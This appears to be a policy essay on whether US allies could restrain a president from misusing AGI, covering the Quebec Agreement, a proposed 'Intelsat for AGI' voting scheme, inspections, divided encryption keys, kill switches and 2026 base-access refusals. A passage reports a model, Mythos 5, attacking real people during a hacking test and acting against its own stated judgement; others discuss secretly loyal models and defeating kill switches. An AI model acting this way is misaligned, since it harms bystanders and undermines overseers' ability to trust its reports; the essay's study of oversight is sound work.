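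London accepted the American terms on ore, and on 7 January 1948 the three governments approved a settlement called a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement between parties who still have differences. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended the veto. The United States got all the Congo ore for two years and could draw on British stocks if that was not enough. None of the main provisions in Arneson's summary gave Britain a right to be consulted about the bomb.

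In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, including health and safety, the chemistry of uranium extraction, and the design of power reactors, but not bomb design. Even this exchange had to stay within each country's laws, and Arneson notes that the United States was more restrictive than Britain would have liked. Britain kept enough ore for its current needs and its place on the Combined Policy Committee. It was also freed from the clause that let the president set the terms for Britain's atomic industry. The settlement removed Vandenberg's reason for putting conditions on aid, which may have mattered more to a nearly bankrupt country than any of the written terms.

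An ally's leverage protects its veto only if the ally chooses to use it for that purpose. Britain lost its veto even though its uranium still gave it leverage. The Americans needed British scientists less once they had built a bomb, but Lovett himself stressed the strength of the British position, including Britain's influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, and in South Africa, which was expected to become the main supplier. Britain could have made its ore conditional on keeping the veto. Instead, it used the ore to get information and goodwill, because it needed American help more than it wanted a say over American bombs.

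### From the bomb to AGI

The Quebec Agreement would not have protected Americans from their own president. It covered only attacks on the other partner and on third parties, so a president who used the bomb on his own citizens would not have broken it. A treaty on AGI with the same wording would not stop a president from using AGI against Congress or the voters. To be useful against a coup, the allies' veto would have to cover some domestic uses of AI, which is a much bigger concession for a country to make.

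Britain also had its own reason to care about American bombing. Lovett told the senators that the British had feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. An ally has no such immediate reason to object when a president uses AI to monitor his opponents at home.

An executive coup might consist of thousands of small uses of AI, few of which would look important enough to refer to London. The decision to bomb Japan was easier to refer, because the Americans knew months ahead that they would need an answer and could put the question in a sentence. The blanket consent of July 1945 is a worrying precedent, because an ally that approved a model for general government use might never get to vote on the particular use that mattered.

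The case also doesn't show whether a veto would hold against a president prepared to break the law. Truman never had to decide whether to honor a British refusal, because Britain agreed to the bomb's use. The Americans later ended the veto by negotiation. A president planning a coup would have less reason to negotiate and might ignore a refusal.

Congress's reaction may be the most awkward part of the precedent, because an allied veto over AGI would be meant partly to protect Congress from the president, yet members of Congress insisted on ending the British veto. Some of their anger was about the secrecy, and they might defend a veto they had voted for that protected their own powers. But Vandenberg objected to consulting foreigners at all, and an open debate in 1943 would probably have prevented the agreement. Roosevelt was able to grant the veto because he did it secretly, but as a result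 nobody in Congress had a stake in keeping it.

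## Who could block what under the voting rules of a US-led project

The Quebec Agreement gave one ally a veto over one weapon. A treaty on AGI would have to share power among several allies and cover far more decisions, so its voting rules would matter a lot. The most detailed proposed rules are in the plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

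Under these rules, the United States could block any decision. Its allies could reliably block only a short list of important ones, and only if four of them refused together. The allies' blocking power also depends on a condition in MacAskill's summary that is missing from his draft treaty.

MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and he doesn't currently plan to continue the work. He has become less sure that an international project is desirable. But a real treaty would have to settle the same questions, and small differences in wording could determine whether allies had any power over a president.

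### How the votes divide

Members would buy shares in the project, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average.

Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

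MacAskill explains the American majority in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He assumes that the project can't succeed without the United States, and that the US government wouldn't accept less influence.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and how easily the United States could reach that threshold depends on which shares count.

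Suppose that countries buy the whole 23% and that countries in good standing can vote too. Every share then carries a vote, and the United States has 52%. It needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and it could get them all from the later buyers, some of whom might not care whether America stayed a democracy. The other eight founders could not block the decision by themselves, because they would need more than a third of the votes and have only 15%.

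If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares carry votes, and the United States has 52/77 of them, or 67.5%. This is just over two-thirds, so the United States can pass a major decision without any ally's vote.

The United States is in an even stronger position if countries in good standing receive profits but no votes. The draft treaty suggests this arrangement, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6%.

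| Countries that vote | Voting shares, as % of all equity | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | 8.0 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | None |

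The project would probably begin in one of the last two rows, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23%. If countries in good standing could vote, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries had bought more than 1% of the total equity. But it would need very little help to reach two-thirds again. If those countries had bought 5%, for example, two average founders could supply the missing votes.

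The rule could also be read as requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, which would give allies far more power. If companies held the 23% and countries in good standing had no vote, the nine founders would have 67% between them, barely above the threshold. Any founder with more than about a third of one percent could then block a major decision. MacAskill probably didn't intend this reading, since he wanted to avoid bureaucracy.

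### Why it takes four refusals

In his summary, MacAskill adds a requirement that two-thirds of the founding members agree to any major decision, whatever their shares. With nine founders, six must agree, so four can block a decision. If the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, this requirement is the only voting rule that lets the other founders block a major decision it supports.

A president would need the support of five of the eight allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would give him four, and any one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be the fifth. Those last four could block him only if they all refused. Each ally would therefore have a much weaker right than Britain had under the Quebec Agreement, which on paper let Britain block a decision alone.

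Suppose each ally has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If blocking a decision takes at least four refusals, the chance of a block is about 19%. If any single ally could block it, the chance would be about 94%. If the allies are more alarmed and each has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance of at least four refusals rises to about 94%.

The rule should stop a plan that most allies can see is dangerous, and it keeps one stubborn government from blocking the project. It would do less against a plan that only one or two allies understood or dared to oppose, as is likely with the early steps of an executive coup.

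The draft treaty omits the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. This may be an oversight, but it is the treaty that would bind governments. If the United States had 67.5% or 77.6% of the votes, it could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. A president could therefore lawfully remove any rights the allies had left.

The founders of the original Intelsat avoided this problem. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other countries, so the United States could not make them alone even if its share grew. An AGI treaty could copy this by requiring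 a fixed amount of support from outside the United States.

Intelsat's rule made an exception for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, lowering the extra requirement to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their help the United States could overcome European opposition by waiting 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, which suggests that they usually bargained until everyone could accept the result. That is encouraging for allies, though none of those decisions involved a president trying to escape the limits on his power.

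The allies got better terms in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the United States at 40% of the votes. It also abolished the American veto, according to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. When they made the interim deal, American negotiators expected to lose influence later, and they accepted this because they wanted to move quickly and control the early choices.

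A similar bargain over AGI might come too late to help. MacAskill's treaty is also interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A president with a voting majority for the first five years after AGI might not need one afterwards. Forethought points out that Washington may be less willing to give up later influence if its lead in AI is growing.

### What allies could not do with a veto

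The United States would have more than half the votes under every way of counting them, so it could block any decision. All eight allies voting together could stop the project from taking some new steps, but they could not make it order an investigation, withdraw a model or punish a member if Washington objected.

This is especially damaging for enforcement, which is on the list of major decisions. If a president broke the treaty, the other members would need American votes to act against the United States. The obvious remedy is to bar an accused member from voting on its own case. Six of the eight remaining founders could then approve a penalty, but the United States might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause. Even a lawful penalty might not work. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage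 from AGI.

The value of a veto also depends on what happens if the members don't agree. For example, limits on the AI's values, including a ban on loyalty to any one person, require a supermajority vote. If the project may not train a model until the members agree on these limits, four allies can hold out until the president accepts the ban. If it may train one without an agreement, the president can block the ban and get an AI loyal to the president. The draft treaty doesn't specify which rule applies.

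A president might also use the US voting majority to build AGI outside the project. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. That would be a serious limit, but the project could change the threshold, and the draft does not list either changing it or approving a member's model as a major decision. The United States could therefore raise the threshold on its own until an American project fell below it. The president would not need to seize the international project's data centres, and the allies could not use their votes in it to find out what he was building elsewhere.

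### Which uses of AI would need allies' consent

With the founders' condition in place, four allies could block any of the draft treaty's major decisions. These include which company develops AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to give a private company the rights to the technology. They also include decisions on membership, good standing, amendments, enforcement, and limits on the AI's values.

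The rule on choosing a company would help protect against abuse by the president. If the project's contractor refused to help him monitor his opponents, he could not replace it with a more obedient company unless five allies agreed. But if dismissing a contractor also counts as a major decision, the rule could protect a contractor's chief executive who was abusing his position, because four allies who depended on his products could block the dismissal.

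Control over intellectual property is clearer. A company head could not lawfully take the project's technology and commercialise it for himself without a supermajority, and his company could not vote for the transfer, however many shares it had bought. He might still control the engineers and computers in practice, which the voting rules do little to address.

Many of the president's most dangerous steps would not need the allies' approval, because the allies would vote on when to deploy a model but not on each use. Approving a model for government work would amount to blanket consent, like Britain's 1945 consent to the use of the atomic bomb.

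A president might be able to use a model before it is deployed. The project's managers could let his advisers use an unreleased model for political strategy and describe this as internal testing. This is the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. A president might also argue that giving the model weights to the Pentagon was a transfer within the project and not a release.

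One clause comes closer to forbidding domestic repression. Countries in good standing would receive a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". The clause doesn't make clear whose soil this is. If it means the soil of any country using the AI, the clause would forbid a president from using the AI to persecute Americans. If it means only the soil of the country receiving the promise, people in other countries would be protected but Americans might not be. Either way, the United States could block enforcement.

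The draft treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a disputed use is major. If the members decided this by simple majority, the president could use the same 52% of the vote to classify giving the police a new AI system as routine and then to approve it, so the allies could veto only the uses he agreed were major.

The treaty could give this job to an independent panel. MacAskill already proposes an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. Alternatively, the treaty could let any founder have a decision treated as major. Blocking the decision would still require four founders to refuse, so one government could force a vote but couldn't dictate the result. This would help only if founders learned of the use in time, and it would cause some delay.

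### Would another design protect better?

The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023 but never created, would have put the most dangerous AI development under international control. This is an appealing protection against an American president, who would not automatically have had a majority. But it would have concentrated a great deal of power in the consortium and required the United States to give up much more than MacAskill asks.

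*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* avoids the need for American consent by leaving the United States out. Middle powers would pool their computers, researchers and data, and the founders would set the voting rules. The blueprint favours quick decisions by appointed leaders, whom member states would oversee. Its supporters think a group of members with different interests would find it harder than a single government to decide to withhold AI from everyone else.

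The voting rules might prevent one member from monopolising the partnership's own AI, but they would give the partners no vote on how the US government used American AI. Their influence would come from depending less on American AI. A government with a good model of its own could criticise a president with less fear that he would cut off its access. The partnership would still need advanced chips, many of which are sold by American companies.

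Another model, called open global investment, would leave AGI development to private companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. Foreign shareholders could vote at company meetings, and the US government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Investors with a lot of money at stake would have a strong reason to oppose a president who broke this promise. Their opposition could help guard against an executive coup that began with a government takeover of AI development.

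Shareholders' ability to restrain a company head would depend on the kind of shares they held. In one illustration of the model, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, for founders and other key parties, carry 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were special, they would carry 91% of the votes. Foreign investors holding only ordinary shares could therefore own almost all of the company but have only about 9% of the votes.

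Even if votes followed ownership, shareholders would have little power over the president. The US government would keep its authority to regulate the company and block its products. Foreign governments could object through diplomacy or regulate the company's products in their own countries, but they couldn't vote down a US government order. The model therefore seems more useful against nationalisation than against a president who abuses regulatory powers.

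*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would have to approve progress by a supermajority before the main training run, after that run, before the project used the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power.

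The board would have no foreign members, but its appointment rules might still restrain a president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. If a supermajority meant four of five votes, the two members from outside the president's party could together block a decision.

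However, the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, not how the government should use it, as far as the two can be separated. A model that obeyed the president perfectly might pass. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority partly to stop the board itself from becoming too powerful, and leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside the proposal's scope.

Its checkpoints would be more useful in a treaty that also covered political abuse. The board could approve internal use for some purposes and not others, and would have to vote again before a model gained new permissions. If MacAskill's founders had the same powers, a president would need another vote before giving his own advisers an unreleased model or connecting an approved one to police databases. Four allies could then block that use, even if they had already approved the model.

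## Inspection, divided keys and kill switches

A veto over a particular use of AI helps only if allies learn of that use and a president who loses the vote cannot go ahead anyway. Inspectors would be responsible for detecting the use. To enforce a veto, MacAskill proposes physical devices that would work even if the president broke the treaty.

### What inspectors would need to see

The most useful evidence would be a record of who uses the most capable models and for what. If a president's campaign staff were using an unreleased model to decide which opponents to prosecute, the record would show it. But the record would also contain military plans and intelligence, some of it about the allies, so even an honest president would have a good reason to keep it from foreigners, and a dishonest president could use the same reason to hide abuses.

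Records of where computing power goes would be less sensitive. A large data centre is hard to hide, and an inspector who knew how many chips it had could ask what any big unexplained share of them was doing. That might expose someone secretly training a new model, but it would not expose a small group with exclusive access to an existing one. If a project ran at least a billion AI workers and a president kept 10,000 of them as private political strategists, the strategists would use at most 0.001% of its computing power.

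Inspectors would also need to know what the developers trained the model to do. The written instructions and training records might reveal an honest mistake, such as a robot trained to obey both the law and the president with no rule about which comes first. Someone planting a secret loyalty would keep it out of the documents, so inspectors would have to examine the model itself.

Allies today mostly inspect AI for risks other than power concentration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, usually before their release. Its tests can show that a model is very good at hacking, but not who in Washington is using it six months later.

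There is also no agreement about how much access an inspector needs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the European Union's code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Evaluators also need more access as models become more sophisticated. An ally that accepted similar wording in a treaty might find in a crisis that it had a right to very little access.

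### Checking a model that is smarter than yours

Shulman warns that a country behind in AI cannot reliably check the leader's systems. This warning applies most strongly to secret loyalties. People could not read the records of billions of AI workers, so inspectors would need AI to do it. An ally without good enough AI of its own could borrow American AI, but that AI might have the same secret loyalty.

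Shulman sees some reason for optimism. He told 80,000 Hours that AI could be more transparent than people, and that two parties might be able to prove to each other how a system works. Inspectors can't examine a general's thoughts directly, but with access to a model's weights they could in principle study everything that determines its behaviour, though they would still have to understand what they found.

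An incident at the UK institute in July 2026 shows how hard that is. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

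An inspector therefore can't treat a model's own account of its actions as good evidence of its aims. The British researchers also had an advantage over someone looking for a secret loyalty, because they had already seen the bad behaviour and only had to explain it.

On the other hand, in this case a foreign government body found a serious fault in one of the best American models and published the details, so allied inspectors can do useful work when they have access. But at the end of November the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors who found no secret loyalty in a model might therefore still be unable to rule one out.

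### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two leading AI models within hours. Anthropic had released both, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company would now need a licence to provide Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere in the world (University of Surrey summary). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

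The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique turned out to come from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic replied that it was narrow and that weaker models could do the same things. Export experts also doubted that the department could lawfully apply export controls to a model that customers use remotely. Anthropic complied anyway, so these doubts did not help foreign users.

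The order made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it covered cyber defenders from international partners, and the order's wording also covered British government testers. Days earlier, the UK institute had been testing Fable 5, and the head of its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had reported "substantial progress" towards a general way around the safeguards, according to The Stack. It is unclear whether the institute kept any access while the order was in force. The institute was running Mythos 5 by July, when the model attacked real people.

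Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain from the Anthropic AI ban. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models if someone could switch them off overnight, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do so a "kill switch" (DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026)). At the G7 summit in Évian, Macron led talks on providing the best models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option.

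Allies had little to threaten Washington with. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

Talks between Anthropic and the US government ended the order after 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and testers at the Commerce Department examined it. Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to future models, rapid warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

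On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement gave American officials more insight into future models but included no comparable commitment to allied officials.

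Allied leaders complained mostly about their own access. They did not treat the episode as a warning about presidential power, even though the administration had just shut down a company's best products with one letter. That may have been reasonable, because the order had a plausible security purpose and lasted less than three weeks. But their reaction suggests that allies could mistake an early step in a seizure of power for a trade dispute.

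If allied inspectors normally had full access and a president suddenly locked them out, the lockout itself could warn their governments that something was wrong. This warning is useful only if lockouts are rare, and they were not rare in the autumn of 2026.

### Access as a favour

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access, though it had given access to comparable American bodies. The company did not publicly explain why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so this might have been an isolated decision by one company.

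Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It had withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, Americans also lose something when Britain is shut out. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects worse, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and might see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A US government that took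 this view would be unlikely to grant allies much deeper inspection rights, however useful their tests were.

Allies can't easily rely on American tests instead. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting new models and to share it with only a select group of companies (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

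Legal powers and agreements between governments are more dependable than goodwill. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but its powers apply to companies and would not let Europeans inspect what the US government does with a model. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement would have made June's order a breach of a promise to Britain, which might have made the White House hesitate, but it would not have restored access by itself.

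Allies can also share what they learn. In October Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). This could make either country harder to mislead, though both depend on the same few American companies for the models.

### A key in nine parts

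MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would have the project encrypt its model weights and give allies parts of the secret key, which they could withhold. Unlocking the weights would take at least six of the nine founding members.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the key is the number 7, and Britain, Canada and Japan want any two of them to be able to recover it. They need someone they all trust, or a computer program, to pick a straight line that passes through 7 when x is zero, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each country then gets one point on the line:

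- Britain gets x = 1, y = 10.
- Canada gets x = 2, y = 13.
- Japan gets x = 3, y = 16.

Britain and Canada can combine their points to find that the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back one step from Britain's point gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Britain alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its single point could have any slope and so could cross the axis anywhere.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. Real versions do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that someone with too few points has no reason to think any key likelier than another. To require six countries, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

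y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each of the nine founders would get one point on the curve.

Four founders could keep the model locked by withholding their points, just as four could block a major decision by voting against it. Withholding points is a stronger check than voting because a president who ignored the four founders still wouldn't have the key. Even if three founders lost their points by accident, the other six could still unlock the model.

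Washington would probably object that any six allies who had the encrypted file could open it without the United States. The project could prevent this by encrypting the file twice, with one key that only the United States held and another that any five of the eight allies could recover. Opening the file would then require the president and at least five allies.

The key protects only stored weights, which leaves a serious gap. Computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the founders unlocked a model in January for ordinary government work and the president began using it against his opponents in June, they would have nothing left to withhold. Unlocking the model would be another form of blanket consent. The weights are also readable during training, and anyone who copied them then would never need the key.

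Divided keys should therefore work best at a definite moment, such as when the project moves a finished model from storage to a new data centre. Covering later uses as well would require computers that stop unless enough founders keep renewing their permission.

### Switches and territory

MacAskill also proposes spreading the project's data centres across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States. The kill switches are meant to be used if the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

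The location of the computers may matter more than the kill switches. Britain can cut the power to a building in Britain without any special device, because it controls the police and the electricity grid. A president would have the same control over the half of the computers in the United States, and could surround the data centres with soldiers, disconnect the foreign switches and let engineers work on the machines for as long as they liked.

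The president could defeat a kill switch that relied on a stop signal just by blocking the signal. A switch that stopped the computers whenever permission from abroad failed to arrive would be somewhat harder to defeat, because cutting the connection would shut them down. He would have to alter or replace the hardware, which would take time and expose what he was doing. However, a broken cable could also stop the project.

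Even if the allies shut down their half, the president might have enough left, since half of a workforce of billions is still enormous. Losing the allied data centres would slow the training of the next model but would do little to stop a president who already had a model good enough for his purpose. He could also take over American data centres that were never part of the project.

A kill switch that any one leader could use would increase the risk of a needless shutdown. Suppose each of the nine leaders has a 2% chance in any year of shutting down the project for a bad reason, such as a false alarm, a hacked command system or a threat from a hostile power. If these events are independent, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 17% a year. Requiring three leaders to act together reduces this to about 0.06%.

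The protection against a real coup would fall by much less. If each of the eight allies had a 50% chance of using its switch against a president who was seizing power, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.6%, and the chance that at least three would do so would be about 86%. On these numbers, requiring three allies seems better than requiring one. A convincing false report could fool several governments at once, which would make needless shutdowns more likely than calculated.

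Requiring three leaders to stop the project would also make blackmail harder. A prime minister who could stop it alone might threaten to do so to get cheaper access to AI or a better trade deal. An outside power could get the same result by pressuring the weakest founder.

Allies might also be reluctant to use switches that hurt their own people. When Anthropic shut down some of its models in June, The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain abruptly lost tools they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been available for only three days. After years of dependence on AGI, a shutdown could be a national emergency, and a president might reasonably guess that the allies were bluffing. The threat would be more believable if the switches stopped only the most capable model and left older ones running. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available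 during the June shutdown.

### Whether the hardware exists

The mathematics of key-sharing is well established, but it is much less certain that hardware could enforce the founders' decisions against a determined host. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, have a mode that hides a running program's data from the machine's operator. Nvidia designed it for customers who don't want to trust a cloud company with their data, and it usually keeps a dishonest one out. It might not work for long against a president who had seized a data centre, because he would have physical possession of the chips, the help of the national laboratories and perhaps the best AI in the world.

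The allies would also have to confirm that the project had installed the devices properly and that nobody had kept a spare copy of the weights. A copy might fit on a handful of disks, and inspectors would probably not find it later, so they would need to be in the data centres before training began.

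## Refusing bases, airspace and intelligence

Nobody has yet built divided keys or kill switches for AGI, but allies already control access to territory that the United States often needs. American forces fly from other countries' airfields and through their airspace, and American intelligence agencies rely partly on what foreign partners collect. A government that objects to an operation can keep its bases out of it by withholding permission, without having to win a vote.

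Several governments refused the United States bases, airspace or intelligence during the Iran war of 2026. Most of the refusals complicated American operations without preventing them, but a Saudi refusal halted one operation within two days.

### Routine use and fresh consent

A base agreement typically permits some uses in advance and requires the host to make a new decision about others. *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover* (Kington, 2026) reports how Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, explained her country's rules to parliament in March 2026. The agreements, which date from 1954 and which later governments have updated, allow "technical authorizations" for logistics and for operations that don't involve bombing, so an official can approve a regular supply flight to Sicily. Any other use, such as launching a bombing raid from the same base,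 needs a vote in parliament.

In Britain, ministers decide whether the United States can use British bases for its operations. The United States has to ask first, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*. A defence minister told Parliament that the government considers each request separately, looking at the nature and purpose of the operation (Parallel Parliament's *RAF Fairford* (2026)).

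Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a president might use the American majority to classify a disputed use of AI as routine. Italy decides whether a flight is routine, because the Americans have to ask Italian officials for permission to land. An AGI treaty could avoid the kind of blanket consent that Britain gave in 1945 by listing the routine uses and requiring fresh consent for everything else.

Even a short list of routine uses might cover a lot. OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, considers it highly likely that some of the precision munitions used against Iran came from American stocks at Ramstein in Germany. Under a rule like Italy's, moving them would probably have counted as logistics.

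### Spain, Italy and Britain

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Spain condemned the attack and refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for it. Spain and the United States operate these bases jointly under Spanish sovereignty. By 2 March fifteen American aircraft had left them, according to flight-tracking maps cited in ThePrint's *US aircraft leave Spain after government says bases cannot be used* (2026). WYSU (2026) reported that more than a dozen refuelling aircraft moved because they could not fly their missions from Spain.

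The next day, President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain (Hussein and Naishadham, *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain*, 2026). This would have been hard because the United States has a trading relationship with the European Union as a whole, as Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Spain With a US Trade Embargo* (2026) pointed out.

Spain did not give way, and on 30 March its defence minister, Margarita Robles, said that neither the bases nor Spanish airspace was available for anything related to the war. Kington describes this as a further step, but The Aviationist (2026) calls it a restatement of existing policy, perhaps meant as a signal. American bombers and tankers had to take other routes, according to *Europe Says No* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's commercial blog.

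At about the same time, Italy refused to let American military aircraft stop at the Sigonella air base in Sicily on their way to the Middle East. The Americans had asked only after the planes took off, and an Italian government source told Kington that this left no time to consult parliament. Meloni's office denied any friction with Washington, but she had already called the attack on Iran "outside the perimeter of international law", and most Italian voters opposed the war. The late request let her refuse without a public quarrel. The case also shows the value of making refusal the default, because the planes could not land unless Italy agreed in time.

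Britain was less firm. It initially refused to let the United States use its bases for the war, reportedly because the attorney general advised that helping might make Britain complicit in an illegal attack. On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, allowed the Americans to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which he said was to destroy Iranian missiles "at source". The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* records that on 20 March the government extended the permission to strikes on missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The permission covered Fairford, an air base in England, and Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean.

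The condition may have limited American operations. B-1 bombers arrived at Fairford on 6 March, and Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher, expected the number of missions from Britain to stay modest unless the policy changed (RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026)). But Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) warns that separating defensive missions from others may be unrealistic during a war. Missiles that could hit British allies were also part of the arsenal that Washington wanted to destroy.

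After American operations resumed in July, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, approved further strikes from British bases. He too called them defensive and continued Starmer's policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

Twelve B-1 bombers left Fairford for the United States on 4 October because American officials believed Iran was planning a drone attack on the base, not because Britain had withdrawn its consent (Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War*).

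None of these three governments stopped the war. The initial strikes went ahead without British bases. The United States had also avoided the need for British consent when it struck Iran in June 2025. Britain had said beforehand that it would have to approve any use of Diego Garcia in a bombing raid. Washington told Britain about the strikes in advance but never asked to use the island, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*.

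### The Saudi refusal

Saudi Arabia had more power over an operation in the Gulf. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and on 3 May Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to help stranded merchant ships get out. Some of the American aircraft meant to protect the ships flew from Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and others had to cross Saudi airspace.

The Saudis learned of the plan when Trump announced it, although the White House says it briefed allies in advance. They refused to let American forces use the base or their airspace for the operation. Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the Saudis feared Iran would retaliate against them and the war would restart. Trump called Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman on 4 May, the day the operation began, but could not change his mind.

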